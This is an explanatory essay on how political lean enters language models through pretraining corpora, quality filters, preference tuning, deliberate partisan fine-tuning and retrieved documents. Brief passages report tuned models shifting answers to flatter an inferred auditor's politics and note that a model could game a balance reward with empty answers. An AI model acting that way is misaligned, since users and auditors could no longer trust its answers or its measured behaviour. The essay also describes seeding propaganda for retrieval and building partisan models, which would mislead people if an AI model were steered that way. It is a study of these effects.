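For the latest version, the team switched to two newer models that err in the opposite direction. On the same kind of test, each missed about half of the left-leaning articles and roughly three in ten of the right-leaning ones, so they would tend to understate the left's share. The team also estimated the lean from the web addresses of news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of the documents in OLMo 3's main corpus, and right-leaning outlets 0.20%. But the list used for that count has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so a corpus that drew equally on every outlet would have a ratio of 3.7 to 1. The leftward lean looks solid to me, but I am much less sure of its size.

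Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also come from different kinds of website. Among Dolma's 25 largest sources, news outlets account for 11% of left-leaning documents and 7% of right-leaning ones. In Dolmino, which went through stricter quality filtering, the figures are 14% and 1%. The Guardian and HuffPost are the main sources of left-leaning text in both. In Dolma, National Review and The Telegraph contribute less right-leaning text than newer online outlets such as FreeRepublic and Townhall. Dolmino's right-leaning text is almost entirely blog posts, and its sources include Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research.

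A model trained on such a mix could learn the liberal case from professional editors and the conservative case from bloggers. It might then write a more polished essay for one side even if both sides had equal numbers of documents, the kind of difference paired-prompt tests are meant to detect. The documents also make different arguments. On climate, the right-leaning ones stress economic stability and national sovereignty, while the left-leaning ones stress urgency and scientific authority.

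### How a page gets into a corpus

Different developers built the four pretraining corpora, but left-leaning documents make up between 69% and 76% of the political text in each. One likely reason is that developers start with much the same web text and select from it in similar ways.

Developers start by collecting web pages. They either run a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page and saves the text, or download Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. A crawler is more likely to reach pages that many others link to, and it misses paywalled articles and sites whose owners opt out of crawling. If one side's newspapers charge for access and the other side's do not, the corpus can tilt toward the free newspapers' side before any filtering.

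Next, the developer removes duplicates with software that finds documents sharing long runs of words and keeps one copy from each group. A column that 200 local newspapers reprinted then counts once instead of 200 times, which reduces the weight of whichever political side relies more on syndicated columns or copied petitions.

The quality filter comes next, and it usually uses a small classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus filtered with two of them. The first was trained on instruction-style examples and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The second was trained on 400,000 documents, and the half that served as good examples were synthetic text and pages that a language model had rated as educational. Each classifier scores web pages by how closely they resemble its good examples, and the developer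 can drop pages that score too low.

None of this involves a question about politics, but classifiers pick up unintended traits. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that some quality classifiers responded to document length. Removing the longest documents from the good examples did not fix this. The effect disappeared only when the researchers also matched the bad examples for length. If a classifier can learn to select for a certain length, it can presumably also learn to select for the prose style of a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

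Developers also filter for toxic or obscene text. The makers of C4, the web corpus whose filter removed LGBTQ text, used a list of forbidden words that now exists in 28 languages, according to Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. Others use classifiers, but *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that these may target different kinds of harm. It also found that quality filters are a poor substitute for harm classifiers. A filter trained to prefer Wikipedia-like text removed 15% of all sentences but kept 93.5% of the harmful ones.

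Finally, the developer decides how much weight to give each source and when the model learns from it. OLMo 2's developers trained it on Dolma for the first 90% of the pretraining computation and on Dolmino for the last 10%. Any political content that passed Dolmino's stricter filters was therefore in the last text the model learned from before post-training.

A quality filter can change the political mix of a corpus even if it doesn't judge documents by their politics. Suppose a crawl contains 100 political documents, 60 with outlook A and 40 with outlook B. The A documents come more often from edited publications, and the B documents more often from personal blogs. A filter that scores edited prose higher keeps 30 of the A documents and 12 of the B documents. Outlook A's share of the political documents rises from 60% to 71%.

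The calculation is easier to extend with odds, because the differences at each step, even small ones, multiply. The crawl has 1.5 A documents for every B document, and the filter is 50/30, or about 1.67, times as likely to keep an A document as a B document, so the odds after filtering are 2.5 to 1. If a toxicity filter then keeps 90% of the remaining A documents and 80% of the remaining B documents, the odds rise to 2.8 to 1, and A documents make up 74% of the total.

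A lower survival rate does not prove that the filter is unfair, because the B pages may really contain more spam. The developer could restore the original split by counting each surviving B document 1.67 times, but someone would first have to label the documents by outlook, which would make the correction more openly political than the filter.

Real filters may have a smaller effect. The left-leaning share of political text is 73% in Dolma and 76% in the more heavily filtered Dolmino. Dolmino also draws on other sources, so filtering may not explain even that difference. Ceron and colleagues did not measure the politics of the raw crawl, so we cannot tell from their figures whether the lean was already on the web or was added by the selection.

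An outlook's share of the training documents may differ from its share of the model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this in post-training, not pretraining. They tuned base models on survey questions, varying one group's share of the example answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. On questions that the examples covered, a group with most of the examples had an even larger majority of the models' answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed much closer to the mix in the examples.

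### Comparing the text with the answers

To compare a corpus with its model, Ceron and colleagues chose eight policy issues, and a second classifier marked documents that supported or opposed each policy. With S supporting and O opposing documents, the corpus's stance is

(S − O) / (S + O),

which runs from −1 to +1. In the Dolma sample, 1,513 documents supported more environmental protection and 376 opposed it, for a stance of +0.60. On free markets and deregulation, 681 supported and 2,134 opposed, for −0.52. Law and order came out at −0.15.

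The team then tested the models on the same issues. OLMo 2 favoured environmental protection, tended to oppose free-market policies and was roughly neutral on law and order. The correlation between the stances in Dolma and those of the OLMo 2 base model was 0.88. The average correlation across the models and corpora was between 0.87 and 0.90, depending on the version of the paper.

The match is close, but it is based on only eight issues, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. In the latest version, the result for Pythia and the Pile is not statistically significant. A correlation also measures only the pattern across issues, not how strong the stances are. It would be the same if OLMo's stances were all half as strong, so it cannot show that a model leans as far as its corpus does.

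A more serious problem is that the stances in the pretraining corpora are so similar, with correlations averaging 0.96. OLMo's answers would therefore probably match Falcon's corpus almost as well as its own, even though OLMo was not trained on it. A correlation between a model's answers and its corpus is what one would expect if the corpus shaped the model, but it is not enough to identify which text did so. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as correlations, not as proof of a causal mechanism.

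OLMo 2's base model is better evidence because it had not yet been trained on dialogues or ratings. It already leaned in broadly the same direction as the finished assistant, though somewhat more weakly, so its lean must come from the pretraining text or from the way the test's questions are posed. If the text is responsible, the cause might be the 4% of Dolma that the classifier labelled left-leaning, but it might also be science pages about climate change that were labelled neutral. Not every lean starts in the corpus, since researchers have traced one geopolitical bias to later training.

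Other studies support parts of this account. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' views on 32 US Supreme Court cases with public opinion and with the models' training data, and found that they matched the training data more closely. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4 and found strong progressive leanings on matters such as abortion and LGBTQ rights. It found C4 fairly balanced on economics, whereas Dolma's documents opposed free-market policies by three to one. The corpora, topics and labelling methods all differed, so it is hard to say which result describes the web better.

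### Experiments that change the text

To show that training text causes a political slant, researchers must change the text and keep everything else fixed. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, did this with two small models: RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator. They collected six corpora of about the same size, one from news sites and one from Reddit for each of left, centre and right. They removed hateful posts, continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each corpus, and gave every copy the Political Compass Test.

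RoBERTa could not hold a conversation, so Feng and colleagues had it fill the gap in "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest change came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most changes were much smaller. On the social scale, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. The researchers took the small shifts as a sign that a lean from the original pretraining is hard to change, perhaps because that pretraining used much more text and time.

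They then tried to make an extreme model by training on more partisan text and making more passes over it. RoBERTa stayed near the centre on economics and did not approach either end of the social scale.

Kamal and colleagues' later finding that neutral text can also move a compass score weakens this part of the evidence. But the second half of the 2023 experiment did not depend on the quiz, and it showed that the politics of the corpus also affected tasks in which the model is not asked for a political opinion. The team turned versions of RoBERTa into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. The left-leaning versions were better at recognising hate speech against Black and LGBTQ people, and the right-leaning versions were generally better when the targets were men or white people. Left-leaning versions were also stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with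 those from CNN and The New York Times, while right-leaning versions did the opposite.

The partisan text in that experiment was not mixed with other text, whereas less than 7% of the documents in Ceron and colleagues' corpora are political. Mixing in unpolitical text probably weakens the effect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 200 left-leaning economics examples shifted its answers in ten other subject areas, and adding 200 unpolitical examples roughly halved the shift.

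A 2026 experiment with larger models found a clearer effect than most of the 2023 experiments. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the same Qwen models on the Wikipedia and Grokipedia versions of 52,304 articles. Grokipedia is the AI-written encyclopedia from Musk's company. Simulated users with different political outlooks then argued with each copy over five turns, and a panel of language models recorded whether the copy accepted their arguments.

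After training on Wikipedia, the smaller model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to accept an argument from a left-wing user than from a right-wing one, after statistical adjustment. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points less likely. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after training on Wikipedia and 0.1 after training on Grokipedia. Because the articles matched, differences in subject cannot explain the result, though differences in style could explain part of it. Elbouanani and colleagues caution that their Grokipedia models do not reproduce Grok.

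This work fine-tuned finished models, so it shows that changing the text can remove or even reverse a lean, but not how much of the original lean came from pretraining. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* comes closer to testing the effect of pretraining by further pretraining Llama 2 on state media, with a general web corpus for comparison.

The cleanest test would be to train several models from scratch on corpora that differ only in their political mix. Nobody seems to have published one, but *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes an equivalent experiment on another subject, in which models of 6.9 billion parameters were pretrained with varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score, a measure of bad behaviour, from 45% to 9%, while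 adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. This makes it more plausible that political text has a causal effect too, although training text may not affect a model's opinions on taxes in the same way.

Post-training weakened the effects that Tice and colleagues found but did not remove them. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes experiments that add documents between pretraining and post-training, in which some effects survive the later training and others tend to disappear when developers train the model to reason. On politics, *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that alignment training made a Llama model's answers look neutral but left the partisan structure inside the model intact.

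## Training after the corpus: developers' tuning and partisan fine-tuning

Some developers publish the base model as well as the finished assistant, so outsiders can put the same questions to both and see what post-training changed. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven such pairs to see which country a model favors in an international dispute, and concluded that this kind of slant begins in post-training, not in the corpus.

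### Seven models before and after tuning

The models came from Mistral AI in France, Meta and Google in the United States, and Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu in China. All were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Bladon and Bent gave them 79 short scenarios with blanks for the names of two countries, and filled the blanks with 28 pairs. In one scenario, a military aircraft from the first country enters the second country's airspace, and the second country shoots it down and kills the crew. The first country blames a navigation error, while the second says the plane entered deliberately.

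The model then chooses, by letter, which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate prompt, which acted less justifiably. A model that really favours China should choose China the first time and the other country the second. Bladon and Bent based their main results on the 31 scenarios where answers usually reversed in this way. They also swapped the order of the countries so that any tendency to choose the first option would cancel out.

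Their score compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two letters:

score = ln [P(China) / P(other country)].

A score of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1. With English prompts, the four Chinese model families scored as follows.

| Model | Developer | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
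| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Alibaba's model, Qwen, went from almost even odds to about 18 to 1 for China. The three Western models all moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one would expect from where their developers are based, with Yi as the exception. If the directions were random, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight. A test that also counts the size of the shifts gives a probability of about 3%. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side, so the result does not show that Chinese models in general are pro-China.

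Qwen's preference was hard to remove with an instruction. When Bladon and Bent told it to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the first question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, which is still odds of about 4 to 1. It also favoured an invented country called Zhaodong over one called Bretherland, so the preference came at least partly from the sound of a name and not only from what Qwen had learned about China. When Qwen could explain its reasoning for a sentence or two before choosing, its final choices split almost evenly, although the underlying odds still favoured China by about 2.3 to 1. Someone reading its written answers might therefore notice far less of a lean than they would expect from the headline figure.

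The language of the prompt also affected the scores, though less consistently. Mistral's tuned model scored −1.46 on favouring France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French. These scores are not very comparable, because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted letters in English, against 60% in French. Chinese prompts moved five of the seven tuned models towards China. They also moved the base models that way, and the difference between the tuned and base models was small enough to be due to chance.

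### Inherited or added later

Bladon and Bent present their result as a challenge to the view that models inherit their slant from the corpus. The last section's best evidence for that view was OLMo, whose base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on issues such as welfare and the environment. The two findings concern different models and different questions. A web corpus contains a lot of argument about welfare, and probably much less about which country's air force behaved better in an imaginary incident. A model could easily learn a position on welfare from its corpus and a position on the incident from later training.

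Base models are also difficult to question. Mistral's gave only 0.04% of its probability to the two permitted letters in English, so its score is almost no evidence of a preference. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political quizzes to five base models and found them close to the centre, about where random answers would put them. But 42% of their replies were unusable, and human and software readings of the replies matched only 56% of the time. Rozado calls this result inconclusive. A base model may have absorbed a political lean that shows only after tuning, even politically neutral tuning, teaches it to answer questions.

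Bladon and Bent accept that, in general, they cannot rule out that the base models already had a lean the test failed to detect. That explanation is hard to defend for Qwen, their strongest case, because its base model gave nearly all of its probability to the two letters and still showed no preference between them.

On left-right questions, post-training seems to strengthen a lean that the model already has. In the latest version of their study, Ceron and colleagues found 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's main corpus, and 6.3 in the example dialogues used in post-training. The dialogues also took stronger positions than the pretraining text on five of the eight policy issues. OLMo 3's base model had no clear position on two of the issues, but on the others its positions kept much the same direction through every stage of training.

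A direct test would run Bladon and Bent's scenarios on OLMo, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a nonpolitical trait, the preference for harmless options. In one version of OLMo, training on example dialogues barely changed this preference from the base model, but training on preference ratings increased it sharply. A sister model went through the same sequence of stages without acquiring the preference. Its preference data compared good reasoning with bad reasoning, while the first model's compared different ways for an assistant to behave. The content of a stage's training examples is therefore a better guide to its effect than the name of the stage.

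### Guidelines, raters and reward models

A political judgment can enter post-training without anyone writing down a political aim. Developers' guidelines for example writers and raters usually call for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Suppose a user asks whether the country should stop all immigration. One draft answer sets out arguments on both sides, and another argues for closing the border. If the guidelines warn against demeaning vulnerable groups, a rater may mark down the second draft for coming close to demeaning immigrants. After thousands of such choices, the model can learn to treat one side's position with more caution. Rozado suggests that instructions to annotators, or the annotators' prevailing norms, could accidentally produce the left lean common among models.

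Tuning usually starts with example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two popular public datasets and measured the models' positions during training. WildChat, a set of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, raised the probability that a small Llama model would answer neutrally on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a set of synthetic tasks, left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support for immigration by 15 points.

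WildChat probably had this effect because GPT-3.5 itself tended to give neutral, refusal-like answers, which the new model copied. A developer who trains on text from another company's model can therefore copy that company's choices too. Liu and colleagues found that a lean can also spread through text that contains no questions of opinion. They tuned some models towards one group's opinions and others towards the opposing group's, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary benchmarks, including one of school mathematics problems. Smaller models trained on those answers picked up some of the corresponding lean, so searching a tuning file for political content would not reveal this influence.

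Preference ratings usually come next. Many developers use them to train a reward model, which reads an answer and gives it a score, r, that predicts what raters would prefer. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose A 60% of the time, the fitted gap between the scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started with. In the ideal case, the result is

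new odds of A over B = old odds × e^(β(r_A − r_B)),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the model began by giving A and B equally often. With β at 1, it ends up choosing A 60% of the time, exactly like the raters. With β at 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and it chooses A 88% of the time. A modest preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model. The starting point matters as well. If the model had originally chosen A only 30% of the time, the same training would take it to 76%.

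Developers normally build the reward model from an existing language model, whose biases it can inherit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Two from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variations of "Love", while the one built on Llama rated "Freedom" higher. Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the pretrained models.

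The experiment means that a reward model could have a political lean even if the raters whose judgments trained it had none. The corpus can influence an assistant twice, first through the base model and again through the reward model that scores its answers. But love and freedom are not party positions, and the experiment does not show that one base model is further left than the other.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant itself to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. With either method, the two answers in a pair must differ politically to teach a political preference clearly. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data usually did little to change the positions models had learned from example answers, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly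 took the same position. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite positions, training did change the models' positions. Someone auditing a preference dataset should therefore compare the two answers in each pair, not just count the pairs that mention politics.

Tuned models may also adjust their answers to who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six tuned models leaned left when the prompt gave no clue about the user, and moved right when the user appeared to be a conservative Republican. Across the six, movement to the right was eight times as large as movement to the left. The study interprets this as the models accommodating an audience rather than expressing a fixed ideology. Alternatively, models that start on the left may have more room to move right, which would also fit the study's finding that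 the furthest-left models moved most.

### Partisan models on purpose

Deliberate experiments make cause and effect easier to see. Rozado used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5, two of them partisan. He trained LeftWingGPT on text from left-leaning authors and publications such as The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and RightWingGPT on text from National Review, The American Conservative and authors such as Thomas Sowell. Both training sets also included partisan answers to political questions, written by GPT-3.5. The left set had 34,434 pieces of text (7.6 million tokens, which are words or parts of words), and the right set had 31,848 (6.8 million tokens). The right set is about as long as fifty ordinary books, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

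After two passes through the fine-tuning data, RightWingGPT had moved towards the right on four two-axis political quizzes, and LeftWingGPT had moved towards the left. A third version, DepolarizingGPT, was trained on material meant to combine left and right perspectives and ended up closer to the centre. For comparison, the 24 finished assistants that Rozado tested averaged −3.69 on the economic scale of the Political Compass Test, where negative scores mean left, and −4.19 on its social scale, where they mean libertarian.

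In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used less data and cheaper equipment. They took conservative posts from Truth Social and liberal ones from Reddit, and had a large Llama model discard any that did not express the desired ideology. The same model then wrote an instruction for each remaining post to answer. This gave 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones. For a second method, the large model wrote a preferred and a rejected answer to each instruction, giving 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning pairs. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer names Fox News and the Heritage Foundation as credible sources, and the rejected answer names The New York Times and the BBC.

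The researchers tuned two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on a single graphics processor, training only a small number of added weights. GPT-4 then rated the models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). After training on the right-leaning dataset, Llama's scores approached 20 and its Political Compass position moved right. The left-leaning datasets moved it left. Mistral called public education "a joke" after right-leaning training and a fundamental right after left-leaning training.

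The evidence from GPT-4's ratings is fairly weak, because Agiza and colleagues used only five prompts, two of them identical. The prompts asked directly for the model's ideology or its opinion of politicians, so the answers show that a model can adopt a partisan voice but do not show that it would add partisan judgments to a summary of a tax form. The training also did not always produce a coherent partisan, since the left-leaning Mistral described itself as a libertarian who believed in the rule of law.

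### Political subjects and political answers

The factor analysis by Kamal and colleagues seems to contradict these experiments. They found that neutral fine-tuning data moved Political Compass scores about as often as political data did (see the section on measurement). For Mistral, all four neutral datasets and all four political ones significantly changed the scores on both scales. For Llama 3, three of the four neutral datasets and two of the four political ones changed the economic score.

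The difference probably comes from what the models learned to do with the text. Kamal and colleagues trained them on classification, conversation, question answering and summarisation. The political datasets covered strongly political subjects, but a model can learn to summarise an article about abortion without learning to oppose or support abortion. Rozado chose data from one side, as did Agiza and colleagues, and many of their examples had the model answer a political question as someone on that side would.

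Kamal and colleagues also counted how often a score changed significantly in either direction. The count shows that fine-tuning disturbs the test results, but because it ignores direction, it cannot show whether training on conservative answers makes a model more conservative. The partisan experiments help answer that question, because the left and right datasets moved copies of the same model in opposite directions. If fine-tuning alone were responsible, there would be no reason for the direction to match the politics of the data.

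Agiza and colleagues saw a similar contrast within their own project. Training on raw social media posts did little to produce the intended ideology, but training on instructions paired with answers worked. Liu and colleagues ran a more controlled survey experiment. When they mixed Democratic and Republican answers, a Llama model's agreement with the Democratic side ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the Democratic share of the examples. The subject matter and format stayed the same and only the answers changed, so the answers almost certainly caused the shift.

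A dataset's political vocabulary is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a model. A government customer could fine-tune a model on thousands of congressional speeches to sort them by topic without making it partisan, though the model's scores on political quizzes might still change. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions with answers from one party would be much more likely to make the model partisan.

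### Training for consistency

Training a model on equal numbers of answers from both sides does not always remove a lean. Liu and colleagues tested different mixtures on eleven versions of Llama that ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of training on example answers brought every version to an even balance when the new set was close to half and half. Direct preference optimisation on a balanced set left the versions near where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing side to reach balance. In some sequences that included reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and receives a score for each, no mixture restored balance.

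Phan and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to reward a model for treating the two sides alike, a method they call Political Consistency Training. They tested it by training Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on about 1,000 prompts. Half of the prompts trained the model to frame political subjects in a balanced way, and half trained it to give useful answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the responses.

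For each subject in the first half, Gemini wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning response to serve as reference points. It then placed the model's response on a scale from 1 to 5 between them, and a 3, the midpoint, earned the most. A model could exploit this by saying only that the issue is complicated. The judge therefore also scored how helpful the response was, and the training program multiplied the two rewards:

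reward = balance × helpfulness.

Because the rewards for balance and helpfulness are multiplied, a perfectly balanced but empty answer, with a helpfulness reward near zero, earns almost nothing. If the two were added, it would still earn the full reward for balance. On the other half of the prompts, the model was rewarded only for helpfulness.

| Measure | Qwen3-14B before | After training | Best score among the other models |
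|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric framing | 20.9% | 61.5% | 47.4% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Helpfulness | 51.6% | 95.1% | 87.6% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% | 91% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

These are large gains for so little data. The first two measures resemble what the training rewarded, and the judges in training and testing used the same list of rhetorical techniques. The third is better evidence that the improvement carries over beyond the training, because another company wrote those prompts for another purpose.

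The model still failed often on framing, though, and its other leanings did not disappear. A model can frame gun control and gun rights with equal care and still favour one when forced to choose. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues had the model choose between outcomes affecting different groups, then estimated how much it valued a life in each group. The estimates became more equal in all four categories they tested, but in one the distance from equality fell only from 1.55 to 1.18 on their logarithmic scale. When the model had to choose between American policy proposals, its preferences became somewhat more centrist but stayed in roughly the same range. Phan and colleagues had not set out to change those preferences.

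The method also depends on its reference responses being equally partisan. If Gemini writes a mild left-leaning response and an extreme right-leaning one, the midpoint between them will be too far right, and so will the trained model. Phan and colleagues checked for this when they chose Gemini, but they did not test reference responses written by people. Their evaluation covers 50 pairs of subjects from American and Western politics. It uses only single exchanges, so it could miss a lean that builds up over a conversation.

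### Rewarding truth without a lean

Neither part of this reward measures accuracy. The midpoint between two partisan accounts is a reasonable target for an essay on gun control, but it could be the wrong answer to a question about who won an election. Phan and colleagues say that the training keeps consensus positions and affects only contested framing. A developer could add a reward for truth to ensure this, but one experiment suggests that such a reward might bring back a political lean.

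Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested three public reward models that developers had trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones. To see whether truthfulness could explain the difference, they then trained their own reward models to score true statements above false ones, using all twelve combinations of four sets of facts and three sizes of the Pythia language model. The sets included science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia. They removed the openly political material they found, which was about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others.

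For the political test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-leaning statement with a right-leaning one on the same topic and in a similar style. The reward models trained for truthfulness gave the left-leaning statements higher average scores in 11 of the 12 cases. Larger models usually leaned further left.

The models may have leaned left because the left-leaning statements were more often true, but the results by topic do not fit that explanation well. It is plausible for climate change, where one side's politicians more often dispute the scientific evidence. In Fulay and colleagues' regression, however, the truth-trained models leaned left about three and a half times as much on labour unions as on climate change, and they favoured the right on taxes and the death penalty. Science cannot settle whether unions are good or whether the state should execute murderers,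 so the models must have picked up something besides truth.

Writing style might also explain the lean. If false statements in the training data used more negations, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model might treat right-leaning statements as false. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, the one written by language models. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because style can take subtler forms than three-word sequences.

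Later work by Christian and colleagues points to a third possibility, that the lean may have been in the base model already. Fulay and colleagues built their reward models on Pythia, which learned from a corpus with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents. Training it to score statements may only have made an existing lean measurable. Training the same models to reward something irrelevant, such as short sentences, would help test this. If they also leaned left, truth would not be the cause. Fulay and colleagues tested only reward models, so their study does not show how far an assistant trained with one would lean.

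Hagendorff (2025) goes much further in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, concluding from this and other research that a model that is both harmless and honest, as developers train models to be, must lean left. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding harm and unfairness, which Hagendorff considers central to liberal morality, while conservatives also value loyalty, authority and the sacred. Honesty means following the best evidence, which people on the far right reject more often on subjects such as climate and vaccines. Hagendorff argues that researchers who call the resulting lean a bias to be corrected are therefore arguing against safety training itself.

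The argument explains how a lean can arise without partisan intent, and it is strongest on questions of fact. It does not show that the lean is inevitable. Hagendorff acknowledges that the guidelines leave out loyalty and authority, an omission developers could change. A model also cannot work out what the top rate of tax should be just by being honest. Google presumably wants its models to be harmless and honest too, yet Americans in the survey by Westwood and colleagues saw the average Google model as close to neutral. Harmlessness and honesty also do not explain why post-training moved Alibaba's model towards China and Meta's away from it.

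Developers can avoid much of the conflict by rewarding accuracy where evidence can settle a question and equal treatment where the answer depends on values. But many political claims fall in between. The claim that a higher minimum wage destroys jobs, for example, is empirical, but the evidence is mixed and people usually make the claim to support a policy. Before training begins, someone has to decide whether to treat it as a question of evidence or of values, and the two parties may disagree about which it is.

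## Supplying documents at answer time: propaganda sites and chosen knowledge bases

Someone who cannot retrain a model can still choose the documents it is given before it answers. These documents can reduce the slant that training would give an answer, or slant it towards a side that training did not favour. A customer may choose the documents, as a government agency does when it builds its own index. Other systems retrieve them from the open web, where anyone can publish, including states that want chatbots to repeat their propaganda.

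### From a question to a handful of passages

Evrópuvefur, an Icelandic website that answers questions about the European Union, tried both a chosen knowledge base and open web search. The University of Iceland runs the site with government funding, and in 2026 the site was preparing for a referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining the EU. For *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini answer 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013, and once from the open web.

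Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents in a fixed collection into passages, often a few hundred words long. A whole report would take up too much of the model's input and cover too many subjects to match any one question well. The split can separate a claim from its qualification, so that "the policy raised wages" ends up in one passage and "but only in cities" in the next. Evrópuvefur's system avoids this by retrieving whole articles, which each answer a single question.

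Next, a small model called an embedder converts each passage into a long list of numbers, and the index stores the lists. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the embedder converts it in the same way, and the software compares it with the passages using a score such as

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|),

where q and p are the lists for the question and the passage. The score is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The system puts the few highest-scoring passages, say five, into the model's input along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. The model then writes its answer.

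On the open web, the model writes its own search queries and picks pages from the results, so the search company's index and ranking also affect what it reads. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) reports that Bing and DuckDuckGo returned more right-leaning news sources than Google. Right-leaning queries also returned more left-leaning sources than neutral queries did, possibly because search engines offset a query's slant. An integrator can reorder the results before they reach the model. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a way to control political lean through this reordering, whichever search method found the documents.

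All of this happens before the model starts writing. The answer then depends on how the model uses the passages, especially when they contradict each other.

### Changing the documents but not the model

The midterm test did not show whether the pages Grok retrieved had caused its Republican picks. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, isolated the effect of retrieval. They asked six models to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer to each of 200 political questions. Scores ranged from −1, if every choice was liberal, to +1, if every choice was conservative.

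Without any documents, the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, scored −0.81, giving the liberal answer about 90% of the time. When it was supplied with the best-matching document from a collection of political texts, it scored −0.47, or about 74% liberal. Two smaller Llama models and one from Mistral also scored strongly liberal without documents and close to −0.5 with them. The retrieved documents themselves averaged −0.43, near where these four models ended up. Google's Gemma 27B hardly changed, going from 0.00 to −0.02.

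Kim and colleagues then retrained the embedder to favour conservative documents, producing versions with different degrees of lean. The answers followed the documents in roughly a straight line:

lean of answers = s × lean of retrieved documents + lean of the model alone + other effects.

The sensitivity, s, differs between models and is low for Gemma. The last term includes the quality and relevance of the documents, and it can be large. Llama 405B moved towards the centre even though the documents it received were liberal on average, which the first two terms cannot explain.

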